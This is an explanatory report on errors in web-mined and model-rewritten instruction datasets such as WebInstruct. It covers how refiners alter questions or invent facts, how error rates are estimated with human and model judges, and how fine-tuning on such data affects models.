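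Peng and colleagues also trained models on rationales written with the answer in view. Qwen3-8B, which could already reason at length, fell from 70.0% to 33.3% on AIME 2025. Much of this drop may have occurred because the training data came from general chat requests and contained little competition-level mathematics. A fairer test used 16,000 of these requests to compare training on such rationales with training on solutions written without the answer. On ArenaHard, a set of open-ended requests, the model trained on the rationales scored 44.0 and the one trained on ordinary solutions scored 45.2. When a different model wrote the rationales and solutions and did the grading, the scores were 35.4 and 37.8.

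The instruction given to the model that writes the reasoning may matter more than whether that model can see the answer. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several instructions, all with the answer in view. Neutral wording left the trained model about one point below a model trained on answer-blind reasoning, while the choice of instruction could account for about fifteen points. The harm rose with how often the correct answer appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning, which was 47.4% of the time in the worst set and 26.6% in the answer-blind set. An instruction to derive the answer first lowered the rate to 36.0% and recovered about two-thirds of the loss.

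The same experiments suggest why early answers are harmful. Training rationales written with the answer visible were shorter, but the model trained on them wrote longer responses in the test and scored worse. It had seen few examples of working towards an unknown result, and it tended to keep writing without reaching one.

WebInstruct's request for steps leading to the given answer seems closer to asking for a justification than a derivation. The refiner also often has only the final answer to work from. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of methods where a model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information, ranks the final answer as the riskiest information to provide, because the learner may memorise it instead of learning from it.

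A model that sees the answer can nevertheless write good explanations if its training rewards them. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained a 7-billion-parameter "teacher" with the reward

r = r_SS − λ r_KL.

The first term is high when a student model, given the explanation, assigns high probability to the correct solution. On its own, this would reward a teacher for repeating the solution. The second term therefore penalises steps to which the student would assign low probability given only the question and the steps so far, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Cetin and colleagues trained one student on these explanations and another on edited reasoning from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, using the same 17,000 questions and solutions. The student trained on these explanations averaged 49.5% on three tests of mathematics and science,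 compared with 46.6% for the other.

Adding the outward signs of reasoning is less effective. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) had an ordinary model solve 50 competition problems many times, kept the correct solutions, and had the model insert self-checks and reflections. Like a refiner, the model was editing text that already contained the answer. Qwen2.5-32B scored 11.5% on a test set of competition problems after training on the original solutions and between 11.1% and 12.4% after training on the edited ones. It scored 19.3% after training on 50 solutions, one per problem, from a model built for long reasoning.

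Length is also a poor guide to quality. Du and colleagues chose progressively longer solutions to the same 50 problems. Accuracy rose from 19.7% to 23.3% as the average length increased from about 2,400 tokens to 6,000, then fell to 22.3% at 7,900. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) used the same 1,000 questions throughout, chose the shortest, the longest or a random one of ten solutions to each, and found that training on shorter reasoning can produce a better model.

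## What does a language model change or invent when it rewrites a pair?

A refiner is supposed to tidy a pair and explain its answer without changing what the pair is about. But it may change the question, drop conditions from it, add facts to the answer, remove a "probably" or a "not", pad the text, or make pairs from very different sites sound alike. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that their refiners sometimes altered the intention of the extracted text, and annotators found that refinement had introduced hallucinations in 10% of a small sample. Their appendix contains examples of such changes, including some in pairs that the team counts as successes.

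### Changes to the question

One of these successes is the pair whose question asked for two main ways of classifying minerals and whose answer listed four properties, such as luster and hardness. The refined question asks for the "primary criteria" used in mineralogy, without specifying how many. The new answer instead divides the criteria into two main categories, physical and chemical properties. The refiner also added crystal form, density, chemical composition and reactions with other substances, none of which were in the extracted pair.

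Yue and colleagues praise the refined answer as more comprehensive and accurate. It fits its question better than the old answer did, but only because the refiner changed both the question and the answer. The new answer is also doubtful because it doesn't distinguish classifying minerals from identifying them. Mineralogists classify minerals mainly by chemical composition and crystal structure, whereas luster, streak and hardness are mostly useful for identifying a specimen.

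The question about Venn diagrams lost much more. A forum user wanted software that would draw a diagram automatically from statements about which sets contain which others. The post gave four such statements and a rough sketch, in keyboard characters, of the resulting diagram. The refiner kept only one statement and dropped the sketch. It also removed any mention of Venn diagrams or automatic drawing, and changed relationships between whole sets to relationships among "set members". Almost any drawing program would now count as an answer. Yue and colleagues class this as a bad case, mainly because of the missing statements and sketch.

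In an economics exercise, the refined question contains part of the answer. The original question is which of two curves would shift, and in which direction, "when Congress goes to war against Canada". The curves are aggregate demand (the total spending in an economy at each price level) and short-run aggregate supply (the amount firms will produce at each price level). The refined question is how the war affects aggregate demand, so a model trained on it no longer has to choose between the curves.

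Some rewriting changes almost nothing. In the pair about sorting seven numbers, the refiner added only a few words, including "in ascending order" in the question. Yue and colleagues object that the extra words don't improve clarity and could dilute the training data. This is slightly unfair, since the original question said only "Sort" and left the direction open. The new answer is no better than the old one, but it contains nothing false.

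### Additions and lost doubt in the answer

The answer that came with the economics exercise was already doubtful. Its writer argued that aggregate demand would shift left because Congress would probably raise tariffs on imports and Canada would do less business with the United States. But wars usually increase government spending, which is part of aggregate demand, so the usual answer in an introductory course would be a shift to the right. The writer listed government spending among the things that push the curve right, but never applied this to the war.

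The refiner kept the conclusion and made the argument for it sound more certain. It turned the writer's view that Congress was "likely" to pass tariff laws into a statement that Congress will raise tariffs. It then gave those tariffs as the cause of the fall in exports, which the writer had blamed on the quarrel with Canada. It also added several sentences on why the supply curve would not shift, a subject the writer had not discussed, and left out government spending. The refined pair therefore repeats what is probably an error in the source, more confidently and without the detail that might have led a reader to question it.

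Yue and colleagues also class this pair as bad, but they object that tariffs affect imports rather than exports. They don't question the direction of the shift in their note. Tariffs can also reduce exports, for example when the other country retaliates, so the refined claim is more incomplete than false.

In the Venn diagram pair, the refiner made a definite statement vague. The person answering had named a LaTeX drawing feature that the site did not seem to support. The refiner replaced this with a warning that "some features may not work in certain settings" and padded the answer with generic advice to update the software or consult the community.

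Refinement also removes differences in voice. Another forum user was stuck on a textbook exercise about the equation of a straight line, showed how far they had got, and asked why an equation was true. The refined pair is a formal exercise that begins with "Demonstrate that", and its answer ends with general remarks about linearity that add nothing to the proof. The mathematics is correct, and Yue and colleagues reasonably count this as a good case. However, a model trained on the refined pair gets no practice in finding where a confused person went wrong, which the original post could have provided.

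### Why refiners make these changes

WebInstruct's refiners are given only the extracted pair, so any explanation they add must come from what they learned in training. They can use this to fill in a missing step in algebra, but also to add properties of minerals that the pair didn't mention.

In *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) gave a model even more freedom to fill gaps. They used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to rewrite Python code and mathematical web pages for pretraining. For mathematics, they prompted it to restore missing context in incomplete questions and answers. If that context isn't elsewhere in the document, the model can only guess at it.

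The refiner's tendencies probably contribute as well. Refiners are usually assistant models, which developers train to give fluent and complete replies, unlike a forum answer that amounts to "this link might help, but it didn't work for me". These tendencies differ between models and tasks. In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2026) simply prompted the small model Qwen3-4B to rewrite web pages, and it tended to produce shorter, summary-like text and remove headings and lists.

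A model may also follow instructions less well when a prompt contains many of them. Fujii and colleagues wrote one prompt to make code meet ten criteria from a style guide, and another, also with ten rules, to make it self-contained and its algorithms efficient. In trials, asking for both sets of changes at once often lowered the quality of the code, so they ran the prompts one after the other. They attribute the problem to the difficulty of balancing several objectives. They give no figures for these trials, but the finding is relevant to WebInstruct, whose refiners had to clean up each pair and complete its reasoning in a single stage.

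Even an instruction that the model follows correctly can have side effects. The style prompt told the model to give functions clear, standard names. Models trained on the result scored about 10 points lower on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, because the tests call functions by unusual names and the models had learned to use standard ones. Fujii and colleagues concluded that MBPP was understating the models' ability and stopped using it. Similarly, a refiner could make the answer to a quiz question wrong by reordering the options while the stored answer remains "D".

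Rewriting still improved most of the results Fujii and colleagues report. The style changes raised scores on HumanEval and a stricter version of it by 7 to 9 points, and the second prompt raised them by another 5 to 6. Rewriting the mathematical pages raised accuracy by 12.4 points on GSM8K and 7.6 on MATH. Some of these improvements came from deliberate changes to the content, such as replacing slow algorithms or turning trivial snippets into instructive examples. The rewriter was also much larger than the 8-billion-parameter model being trained, so part of the gain may come from knowledge the rewriter added. Higher scores are therefore weak evidence that a rewriter preserved the meaning of its sources.

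### How often rewriters depart from their sources

The most detailed measurements of faithfulness come from medical text. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) had three small open models paraphrase hospital notes, and they checked the facts in the output of two of them. One Gemini model split each original and each paraphrase into single factual claims, such as "the consolidation is on the left", and another judged whether each claim followed from the other version. Precision is the share of claims in the paraphrase that the original supports, so inventions and misreadings lower it. Recall is the share of claims in the original that the paraphrase supports, so omissions lower it.

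| Rewriter and notes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all 25 notes | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, five long notes | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, five long notes in chunks | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B, all 25 notes | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Mistral 7B, five long notes | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Mistral 7B, five long notes in chunks | 0.94 | 0.78 |

Both models left out far more than they invented. Llama lost about two-fifths of the facts overall, and more than two-thirds in notes of over 2,000 words. When the researchers cut the long notes into chunks of about 150 words and had the models rewrite each one separately, the models kept more facts but also made more unsupported claims. Often, the model had filled a gap in one chunk with something plausible because the relevant information was in another.

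The second finding is more relevant to WebInstruct. Its pairs average about 500 tokens, so a refiner is less likely to lose track of the text than in a long hospital note. But a refiner that sees a pair without its source page lacks context, as does one that sees a chunk without the rest of the note. *MegaScience* reduced this problem by showing its refiner the source document.

One of the researchers also examined a sample of the unsupported claims and found that most came from misreading the context. One paraphrase stated that a scan had confirmed damage from a stroke, when the note described this only as likely. Another stated that a patient had taken iron supplements, when the note recorded only a laboratory test related to iron. A blood pressure reading of 142 became a breathing rate of 142 per minute, and a current smoker became a former one. The database's curators had removed patients'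 names, but one paraphrase supplied the name "Mr. John Doe".

These figures are rough, because they come from only 25 notes, and Gemini models did both the splitting and the judging. A much larger test supports the finding about lost detail. Liu and colleagues trained models on either the original notes or the paraphrases to assign diagnosis codes to patients, choosing from about 8,000 codes. Scores were 4–10% lower with paraphrases of whole notes, but predictions of death in hospital or readmission within 30 days hardly changed. The loss of many details can therefore go undetected on a benchmark that requires only the gist of a text.

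A language model can invent facts even when its prompt forbids it. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Signal Live?*, rewrote French medical web pages to train a model that labels and classifies medical text. Their prompt told the rewriter not to invent medical facts, values or entities, and an earlier step discarded pages with too little medical content, partly to prevent fabrication. A judge model then compared 501 rewrites with their sources and found invented facts in 9.0%, changed clinical relations (such as which treatment goes with which condition) in 3.6%, altered negation in 1.6%, and at least one of these problems in 10.4%.

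The researchers read every rewrite that the judge had marked for invented facts and agreed with most of the verdicts. The rest were ambiguous cases, harmless explanations, or permitted changes to personal details. Two problems recurred. When a page contained little usable information, the rewriter sometimes made up a fluent clinical story. It also turned cautious statements into confident ones, and in one case reversed the meaning of a prescribing guideline.

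The true rate could be higher or lower. The researchers did not report a similar review of rewrites that the judge had passed, so they may have missed some inventions. Their three categories also don't cover omissions. They sampled 167 rewrites from each of three sources, so a collection of Wikipedia articles counts for a third of the sample average, although it supplied only about 26,000 of the dataset's 13.6 million documents.

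How much a rewrite invents also depends on the model. Huang and colleagues compared 19 rewriting set-ups, using a judge model to score each from 0 to 5 on avoiding invented facts and on keeping the medical content. Scores for avoiding inventions ranged from 1.88 to 4.77. When Qwen3-30B reasoned before rewriting, its score for avoiding inventions rose from 4.44 to 4.69, but its score for keeping content fell from 4.36 to 3.84, and its output shrank from 72% of the source's length to 32%. A model can thus avoid some inventions by writing less, but it then loses more of the original.

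None of these studies looked at instruction pairs, so their rates may not apply here. An invented detail about a patient is nearly always false, because the rewriter has no other information about that person. An unsupported addition to a science question may well be true, as density is a property of minerals. On the other hand, the medical prompts asked for paraphrases or faithful rewrites, whereas WebInstruct's refiners were asked to add material. Rewriting can also ruin a question more easily than a long document, because dropping one condition can make the stored answer wrong.

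### Training a rewriter to be faithful

Builders can also train a rewriter to be faithful instead of relying on a prompt. Yu and Xiong did this with reinforcement learning, using small models of 1 and 4 billion parameters to rewrite ordinary web pages for pretraining. For an original page x and a rewrite x′, the reward is

r = 3[Q(x′) − Q(x)] + B + S + L.

Q is a quality score from another model, based on 13 criteria that include coherence, topic focus and new knowledge. The other terms each equal 1 if the rewrite passes a test and 0 if it fails. For B, the rewrite's similarity to the original must be at least 0.65 on BERTScore, which matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other and combines the similarities. For S, the rewrite must have the same kind of layout as the original, and for L, it must be no more than 1.25 times as long. The rewriter produces eight versions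 of each page during training, which makes it more likely to produce versions like those with above-average rewards.

Without the faithfulness terms, the quality score rose quickly while similarity, layout and length all got worse. Yu and Xiong then trained models with 400 million parameters on a mixture of original and rewritten pages, and tested them on 22 tasks, with scores scaled so that 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. The models scored 21.7 when the rewriter was trained with the full reward, compared with 19.5 without the faithfulness terms and about 19 for original pages alone. Describing the same goals in the prompt, without further training the rewriter, gave 19.9, almost the same as an ordinary prompt (19.8).

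One study measured faithfulness directly by checking whether rewrites of 30,000 pages supported, omitted or contradicted the pages' key points. Its trained rewriter preserved 95% of the points and omitted up to 92% fewer than prompting-based methods did. This is strong evidence that training can greatly reduce omissions.

The check is much weaker evidence about inventions. It starts from the key points of the original, so a rewrite that keeps all of them and adds a false one still gets a perfect score. The reward has a similar gap, because a rewrite can be a quarter longer than its source, which leaves room for new claims. BERTScore is also a poor test for small edits that change the meaning, such as replacing "it is likely that Congress will" with "Congress will" or removing a "not", because they affect only a few tokens in a long text. Once a rewrite has passed the 0.65 threshold, staying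 closer to the original doesn't increase its reward, but a higher quality score still can, and a confident false statement may read as coherent and informative.

This reward would also need changes before it could be used for refinement. The distance problem originally had only a bare answer, and a limit of 1.25 times the original length would have left no room to explain it. A rewriter trained under this limit might clean up pairs well but leave most bare answers without reasoning. A builder could instead require that the question and final answer keep their meaning, and check separately that the added steps are valid. Even then, a perfectly faithful rewriter would keep the wrong curve shift in the economics exercise.

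### One refiner or two

Because one model may rewrite millions of pairs, its habits can spread through a whole dataset. Fujii and colleagues warn that their data may reflect the rewriter's tendency to use certain variable names or ways of solving problems. Yue and colleagues tested their choice to use two refiners by training three copies of Mistral-7B. Two were each trained on a different refiner's pairs, and the third on both sets merged. All three trained for 9,000 steps with the same batch size, so the third model had more varied data without extra training.

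| Test | Mixtral's pairs | Qwen's pairs | Merged pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 62.9 | 65.4 | 65.6 |
| MATH | 29.1 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics) | 56.5 | 60.6 | 60.5 |
| TheoremQA | 26.1 | 23.5 | 24.8 |
| ARC-C | 78.3 | 80.8 | 81.8 |
| Average | 50.6 | 51.8 | 52.7 |

The merged data came first on only three of the five tests, although Yue and colleagues describe it as consistently better. Qwen's pairs were marginally better on MMLU-STEM, and Mixtral's were better on TheoremQA by 1.3 points. On average, the merged data beat Qwen's pairs by 0.9 points, but Yue and colleagues don't report repeated runs that would show how much scores vary by chance.

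The differences between the two refiners are larger on some tests, reaching 4.1 points on MMLU-STEM. Since both worked from the same kind of extracted material, this suggests that the choice of refiner noticeably affects what a model learns. It is less clear that two refiners are better than one because they write differently. Two rewrites of each pair by the same model might have helped just as much by giving the trained model a second wording, but the experiment didn't test this. It also didn't measure errors, so the merged data could have performed better while containing just as many.

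Yu and Xiong found signs that a uniform style can hurt larger models. In one of the methods they compared, a 7-billion-parameter model rewrote every page in the style of Wikipedia. Adding these rewrites to the original pages raised the average score of a 400-million-parameter model from 19.0 to 19.5, but lowered that of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 35.4 to 34.0. They suggest that limited diversity and weaker preservation of the original text caused the drop, though the experiment cannot separate the two.

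## How many of the finished pairs are wrong?

The two published estimates for WebInstruct seem to conflict. Its builders found that refinement had added hallucinations to 10% of a small sample. A later paper, by two of the same researchers and a colleague, reports that GPT-4o judged about 44% of responses wrong, and elsewhere puts the share above half. Much of the gap arises because the two checks counted different things.

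### Fifty pairs checked by people

Yue and colleagues had human annotators compare 50 randomly chosen refined pairs with their extracted versions. Refinement improved 39 of them (78%) and introduced hallucinations in 5 (10%). If no pair fell into both groups, the other 6 showed neither effect.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the dataset is "generally accurate with a low error rate", but 50 pairs are very few to represent 10 million. A Wilson interval shows how far chance could have moved the result. For a share p in a sample of n, it runs between the two values of

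[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.10 and n = 50, the interval is about 4% to 21%, or from roughly 400,000 to 2.1 million pairs in the full dataset.

Comparing a finished pair with the extracted pair tests faithfulness, so it can't reveal a wrong answer that was already on the web page. A pair judged "improved" isn't necessarily correct, either. Yue and colleagues count the quiz question about biased language as a good case, although its answer is doubtful and its explanation is false, and they count the correctly sorted list of seven numbers as a bad case.

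Yue and colleagues write that the annotators judged whether the refined examples were "correct and significantly better" than the extracted ones. If the annotators worked out every answer themselves, at least 78% of the sample was right. But the paper doesn't describe any such checking, and the quiz question suggests that the team could overlook a bad answer when the presentation had improved.

### Fifty thousand pairs graded by GPT-4o

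Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, trained a model to criticise answers instead of imitating them. For this they sampled 50,000 pairs from WebInstruct and had GPT-4o write a critique of each response. The prompt presented the response as a student's work and asked for a brief explanation of whether it was correct, followed by a verdict of "right" or "wrong". GPT-4o judged about 56% of the responses correct and the other 44% wrong.

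The same page of the paper also gives the sample an error ratio of "over 50%". That contradicts the 44% if both figures measure the same thing, because the critiques cover the same sample. The gap is too large to be chance, since the margin of sampling error for 50,000 pairs is less than half a percentage point. Wang and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, but the 44% is the better figure to use because they describe how they obtained it.

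GPT-4o judged each response without the original web page or a reference answer, so its verdicts depended on its own knowledge of the subject. In the same paper's comparison of models, an earlier version of GPT-4o scored 81.1% on MATH but 54.7% on TheoremQA. Checking a solution can be easier than finding one, but the verdicts on the harder problems were probably less reliable. The verdicts still had some value, since models trained only on responses GPT-4o had passed scored higher on average than models trained on the unfiltered sample.

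GPT-4o could also be strict. Wang and colleagues print its critique of a response about what mitosis, the ordinary form of cell division, does for eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus). GPT-4o accepted what the response said about growth, tissue repair and cell replacement, but marked it wrong for adding that mitosis helps to produce eggs and sperm. GPT-4o attributed those to another process, meiosis. That is correct for animals, but the question was about eukaryotes in general, and mosses and ferns produce eggs and sperm by mitosis. A response in the 44% may therefore be mostly right, or even entirely defensible.

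### What each check would miss

The two checks would disagree about many pairs even if both were done without mistakes. In the exercise that lost its exponent, the question asks for the remainder when 210 is divided by 7, but the stored answer is still 2. If the refiner leaves both unchanged, an annotator who compares the refined pair with the extracted one will find nothing added, but a judge model that solves the question will get 0 and mark the pair wrong.

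The forum question about Venn diagrams shows the reverse. The refiner removed most of what the person had asked for, which is obvious from comparing the two versions. But a judge model is given only the finished pair, and a suggestion to try LaTeX is a passable answer to the vague question about drawing software that the refiner left.

So the 10% covers hallucinations introduced in refinement, including those that leave a plausible pair, while the 44% covers wrong answers from any stage, including source errors. If both figures were exact, and every hallucination made its answer wrong, about 34% of pairs would be wrong for some other reason. Some of those errors would come from web pages, conversion or extraction. Others could be mistakes by the refiner that the annotators missed or didn't count as hallucinations.

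A third of answers being wrong in these ways would be a high share for a dataset drawn mainly from exam-style pages, so some of the 44% may be the judge's own mistakes.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Wang and colleagues read 50 of GPT-4o's critiques and found inaccuracies in roughly 20%. They print two of these, one in each direction.

In the first, the question was about a flawed argument involving random points on a sphere with many dimensions. The response explained that the points in the argument weren't chosen independently and uniformly. GPT-4o made much the same objection, then concluded that the response was wrong.

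In the second, the task was to find the roots of 43x²/5 + 5x + 28/5, and the response gave (−5 ± i√4191)/86. Its working contained the number 213, from which 4191 doesn't follow. GPT-4o tried to justify the step by writing that √213 · √19.67 is about √4191, although nothing in the problem produces 19.67. It then marked the response as correct.

Wang and colleagues correct the answer to (−25 ± 5i√213)/86, which is also wrong. The quantity under the root, b² − 4ac, is 25 − 192.64 = −167.64, but the response had miscalculated it as −213. The true roots are (−25 ± i√4191)/86. Their product is 28/43, as it should be for this equation, whereas the product of the paper's corrected roots is too large. The refiner probably took 4191 from the stored answer, since its own working couldn't have produced it. On this pair, the refiner, the judge model and the researchers checking the judge all made mistakes.

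If the judge's error rates are known, it is possible to correct the total without finding the individual mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of wrong pairs that the judge marks wrong, and specificity is the share of right pairs that it marks right. The observed share of "wrong" verdicts has two parts, the wrong pairs it catches and the right pairs it condemns:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

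Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If GPT-4o has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85, the true error rate is (0.44 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.29/0.75, or about 39%. Out of 1,000 pairs, 387 would be wrong and 613 right. GPT-4o would mark 348 of the wrong pairs and 92 of the right ones as wrong, giving the observed total of 440.

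These error rates are assumptions, since Wang and colleagues didn't measure sensitivity and specificity separately. Other plausible values change the result considerably:

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected share of wrong pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 32% |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 39% |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 52% |

A judge that rejects many right answers makes the observed error rate too high, and one that accepts many wrong answers makes it too low. The formula also assumes that the judge is equally accurate on every kind of pair, which is unlikely in a dataset that mixes school arithmetic with advanced mathematics. As the judge's sensitivity and specificity approach those of random guessing, the denominator approaches zero and small errors in the inputs cause large changes in the result.

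The hand check of 50 critiques gives a rough range without any assumed values. The true share of wrong pairs would be 44 − 20 = 24% if all the inaccurate critiques, 20% of the total, had marked correct answers as wrong, and 44 + 20 = 64% if they had all marked wrong answers as correct. The real range is probably narrower, because some of the inaccurate critiques reached the correct verdict and only explained it imprecisely. But the 20% comes from only 50 critiques, and its Wilson interval runs from 11% to 33%.

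The two estimates could therefore agree. If the annotators in the first check verified every answer, which is the most generous reading, up to 22% of pairs were wrong, with an interval of 13% to 35%. A true rate between a quarter and a third would then fit both checks, provided GPT-4o was too harsh more often than too lenient. If the annotators mainly compared presentation, which seems more likely, their result sets no upper limit and the rate could be well above a third.

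If subject experts correctly graded about 370 randomly chosen pairs, researchers could estimate the share of wrong pairs to within about five percentage points. They could also run the judge model on the same pairs to estimate its sensitivity and specificity, then use those figures to adjust for its mistakes on a much larger sample.

### High scores for questions, not answers

A dataset can score very well on a quality check that covers only its questions. Yuan and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rate the questions in NaturalReasoning on a ten-point scale, and 98% scored 7 or more, which they counted as high quality. The model also rated a random tenth of the questions in each of three other datasets, including WebInstruct, and the highest share of high-quality questions among these was 87%.

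The rating prompt contains only the question, so a question with a wrong reference answer can get full marks. The criteria are that the question is clear and self-contained, has one correct answer, needs several steps of reasoning, doesn't depend on a figure or other outside material, and is at graduate level or above. Datasets built from school problems are at a disadvantage because easy questions may lose marks however good their answers are.

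The same model also wrote the questions, under instructions that asked for much the same qualities, such as being self-contained and well defined. It may therefore favour its own style or fail to notice its own omissions. One example question in the paper, a version of a well-known puzzle, describes five cards with letters and numbers on them and a rule that a vowel on one side means an odd number on the other. It asks for the smallest number of cards one must turn over to test the rule, but it leaves out what the visible sides show, and the answer depends on that. The question still has a reference answer, though Yuan and colleagues don't give the question's score.

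In another experiment, they had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct judge whether its own responses to 12,349 science questions met the standard set by the reference answers. It rejected 4,703 of the responses, or 38%.

This measures disagreement, not the error rate of the reference answers. When the two differ, the response may be the one that is wrong, and the questions were chosen for their similarity to GPQA, a very difficult science test. The judging prompt also allowed a response to fail for poor reasoning or incompleteness, even if its final answer matched. Many of the longer reference answers are only summaries or useful clues, according to Yuan and colleagues, so a full response may not match them closely. They acknowledge that the reference answers contain some noise but don't estimate how much.

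### An earlier catalogue of errors

Researchers had begun to sort the errors in instruction data before WebInstruct existed. In *DONKII*, Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2023) examined three datasets, none of which a model had mined from the web. P3 and Super-NaturalInstructions contain existing language-research datasets that were turned into instructions, mostly with templates. Alpaca contains 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model.

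Weber-Genzel and colleagues sorted the errors into six categories:

- incorrect output, such as an empty response, a reversed yes-or-no label or a reply that doesn't follow the instruction
- factual and mathematical errors, such as giving the average of 10, 12 and 15 as 12.67 (it is 12.33)
- noise, such as the words "No input required" where the input should be
- underspecified input, such as a request to summarise an article that is missing
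- a need for images, tables or web access that a text-only model doesn't have
- corrupted formatting, such as missing spaces

Most of these also occur in mined pairs. For example, a question about "the shaded region" is underspecified without its figure. But the catalogue has no category for a rewrite that departs from its source, because these datasets had no refinement stage. It also leaves out hallucination and toxic content as subjects needing separate treatment.

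The error counts can't be read as rates for whole datasets. For Alpaca, the team started with 300 examples that were absent from a version cleaned by volunteers, so faulty examples were likely to be overrepresented. They matched each with a similar example from the cleaned version and looked for pairs in which one was clearly worse. This produced 146 faulty examples, of which 77 contained noise, 29 needed something other than text, 14 had factual or mathematical errors, 13 had incorrect output and 13 had underspecified input. For Super-NaturalInstructions, the team compared early and corrected versions of 17 tasks and collected 585 faulty examples. For P3, they added errors to 12,237 examples after finding similar errors in the original data.

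The annotation was difficult even for experts, who sometimes missed crucial details when working alone and changed some of their judgments after discussing the examples. The team therefore counted an error only when all three annotators agreed after discussion. This is another reason to be cautious about the 50-pair check of WebInstruct, where spotting a wrong answer could require solving a mathematics or physics problem.

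Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested automatic ways of finding errors. The best on average trains a model on the dataset and gives each example the score

−(1/E) Σ (1/L) Σ p,

where p is the probability that the model assigns to a token of the stored response. The inner sum runs over the response's L tokens and the outer one over the E passes through the data. A high score means that the model kept finding the response unlikely, which may be a sign of an error.

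They measured success by average precision, which is 100 if every faulty example ranks above every sound one. The method scored 84.3 on errors planted in P3, against 50.0 for a random ranking. It did much less well on naturally occurring errors, scoring 48.1 against 34.9 on Super-NaturalInstructions and 55.4 against 45.1 on Alpaca. Natural errors are often harder to spot than planted ones, so a builder who tests a judge model on pairs spoiled on purpose will probably overestimate its sensitivity. The correction formula will then give too low a rate of wrong pairs.

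Some of the errors reappeared in trained models. One P3 template asks whether two questions have the same meaning, but a processing fault had left its stored response empty every time. When the team gave this template to T0, a published model trained on P3, T0 always gave an empty response.

In another experiment, the errors had little effect. The team trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 6,985 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions, one with errors in about 8% of them and one with those examples corrected. On a measure of overlap with the correct responses, the first model scored 35.7% and the second 35.9%. The first model also gave correct answers to some questions that had wrong answers in its training data. The empty responses may have done more harm because every example of that template had the same fault, so no correct examples contradicted it.

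### What researchers have counted

Direct checks of this kind are still uncommon. In *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) find that most evaluations of model-generated data train a model on it and measure how scores change, and that methods for examining the data itself are less developed. They also warn that using language models to score or filter data introduces biases specific to those models.

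The table below lists the main error counts for mined, rewritten and other instruction data. The percentages can't be added or ranked, because they come from different datasets and are based on different definitions of an error. Two of the most familiar defects in WebInstruct, missing explanations and destroyed formatting, have no count.

| Defect | Who measured it, and how | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
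| Hallucination added by refinement | Yue and colleagues, human annotators | 50 WebInstruct pairs | 10% |
| Wrong answer from any cause | Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o | 50,000 WebInstruct pairs | about 44% (also given as over 50%) |
| Inaccurate critique by the judge model | Wang and colleagues, reading by hand | 50 critiques | roughly 20% |
| Answer without an explanation | Yue and colleagues, general observation | no count | "a large portion" of extracted pairs |
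| Formatting destroyed before refinement | Yue and colleagues, general observation | no count | "common" |
| Low-scoring question | Yuan and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 2.8 million NaturalReasoning questions | 2% |
| Model's response rejected against the reference answer | Yuan and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 12,349 NaturalReasoning questions | 38% |
| Invalid pair after extraction | Jia and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 421,320 VisualWebInstruct pairs | 14% |
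| Recorded answer not confirmed by the forum thread | *Omni-MATH*, human annotators | 1,100 competition problems | up to 19% |
| Invented fact, changed clinical relation or altered negation | Huang and colleagues, judge model | 501 rewritten medical pages | 10.4% |
| Any of the *DONKII* error types | Weber-Genzel and colleagues, human annotators | 300 preselected Alpaca examples, each with a match from the cleaned version | 146 faulty examples (not a rate) |

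## What happens to models fine-tuned on mined pairs?

The two main experiments with WebInstruct gave opposite results. In 2024, Yue and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on the full dataset, and all four improved, Mistral-7B by 14 points on average. In 2025, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three other base models on 50,000 pairs from the dataset, and all three got worse at mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B by 17 points. Wrong answers in the data probably explain only part of the loss in the second experiment.

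### Gains from the full dataset

Yue and colleagues trained each model for two passes over the 10 million pairs, then tested it on seven benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH, TheoremQA, ARC-C, MMLU-STEM, GPQA and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 reasoning tasks that were difficult for earlier language models. Every prompt included a few worked examples, which show a base model how to lay out its answer.

| Base model | Average before | Average after | MATH | GSM8K |
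|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 38.8 | 52.8 | 11.2 → 36.7 | 36.2 → 68.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 45.5 | 54.3 | 21.3 → 35.8 | 54.8 → 70.4 |
| Yi-34B | 50.7 | 56.4 | 15.9 → 35.0 | 67.9 → 75.6 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 52.4 | 58.9 | 28.4 → 39.0 | 74.4 → 75.4 |

The models that started with higher averages generally gained less. Mistral improved on all seven tests, but by only 2.9 points on BIG-Bench Hard.

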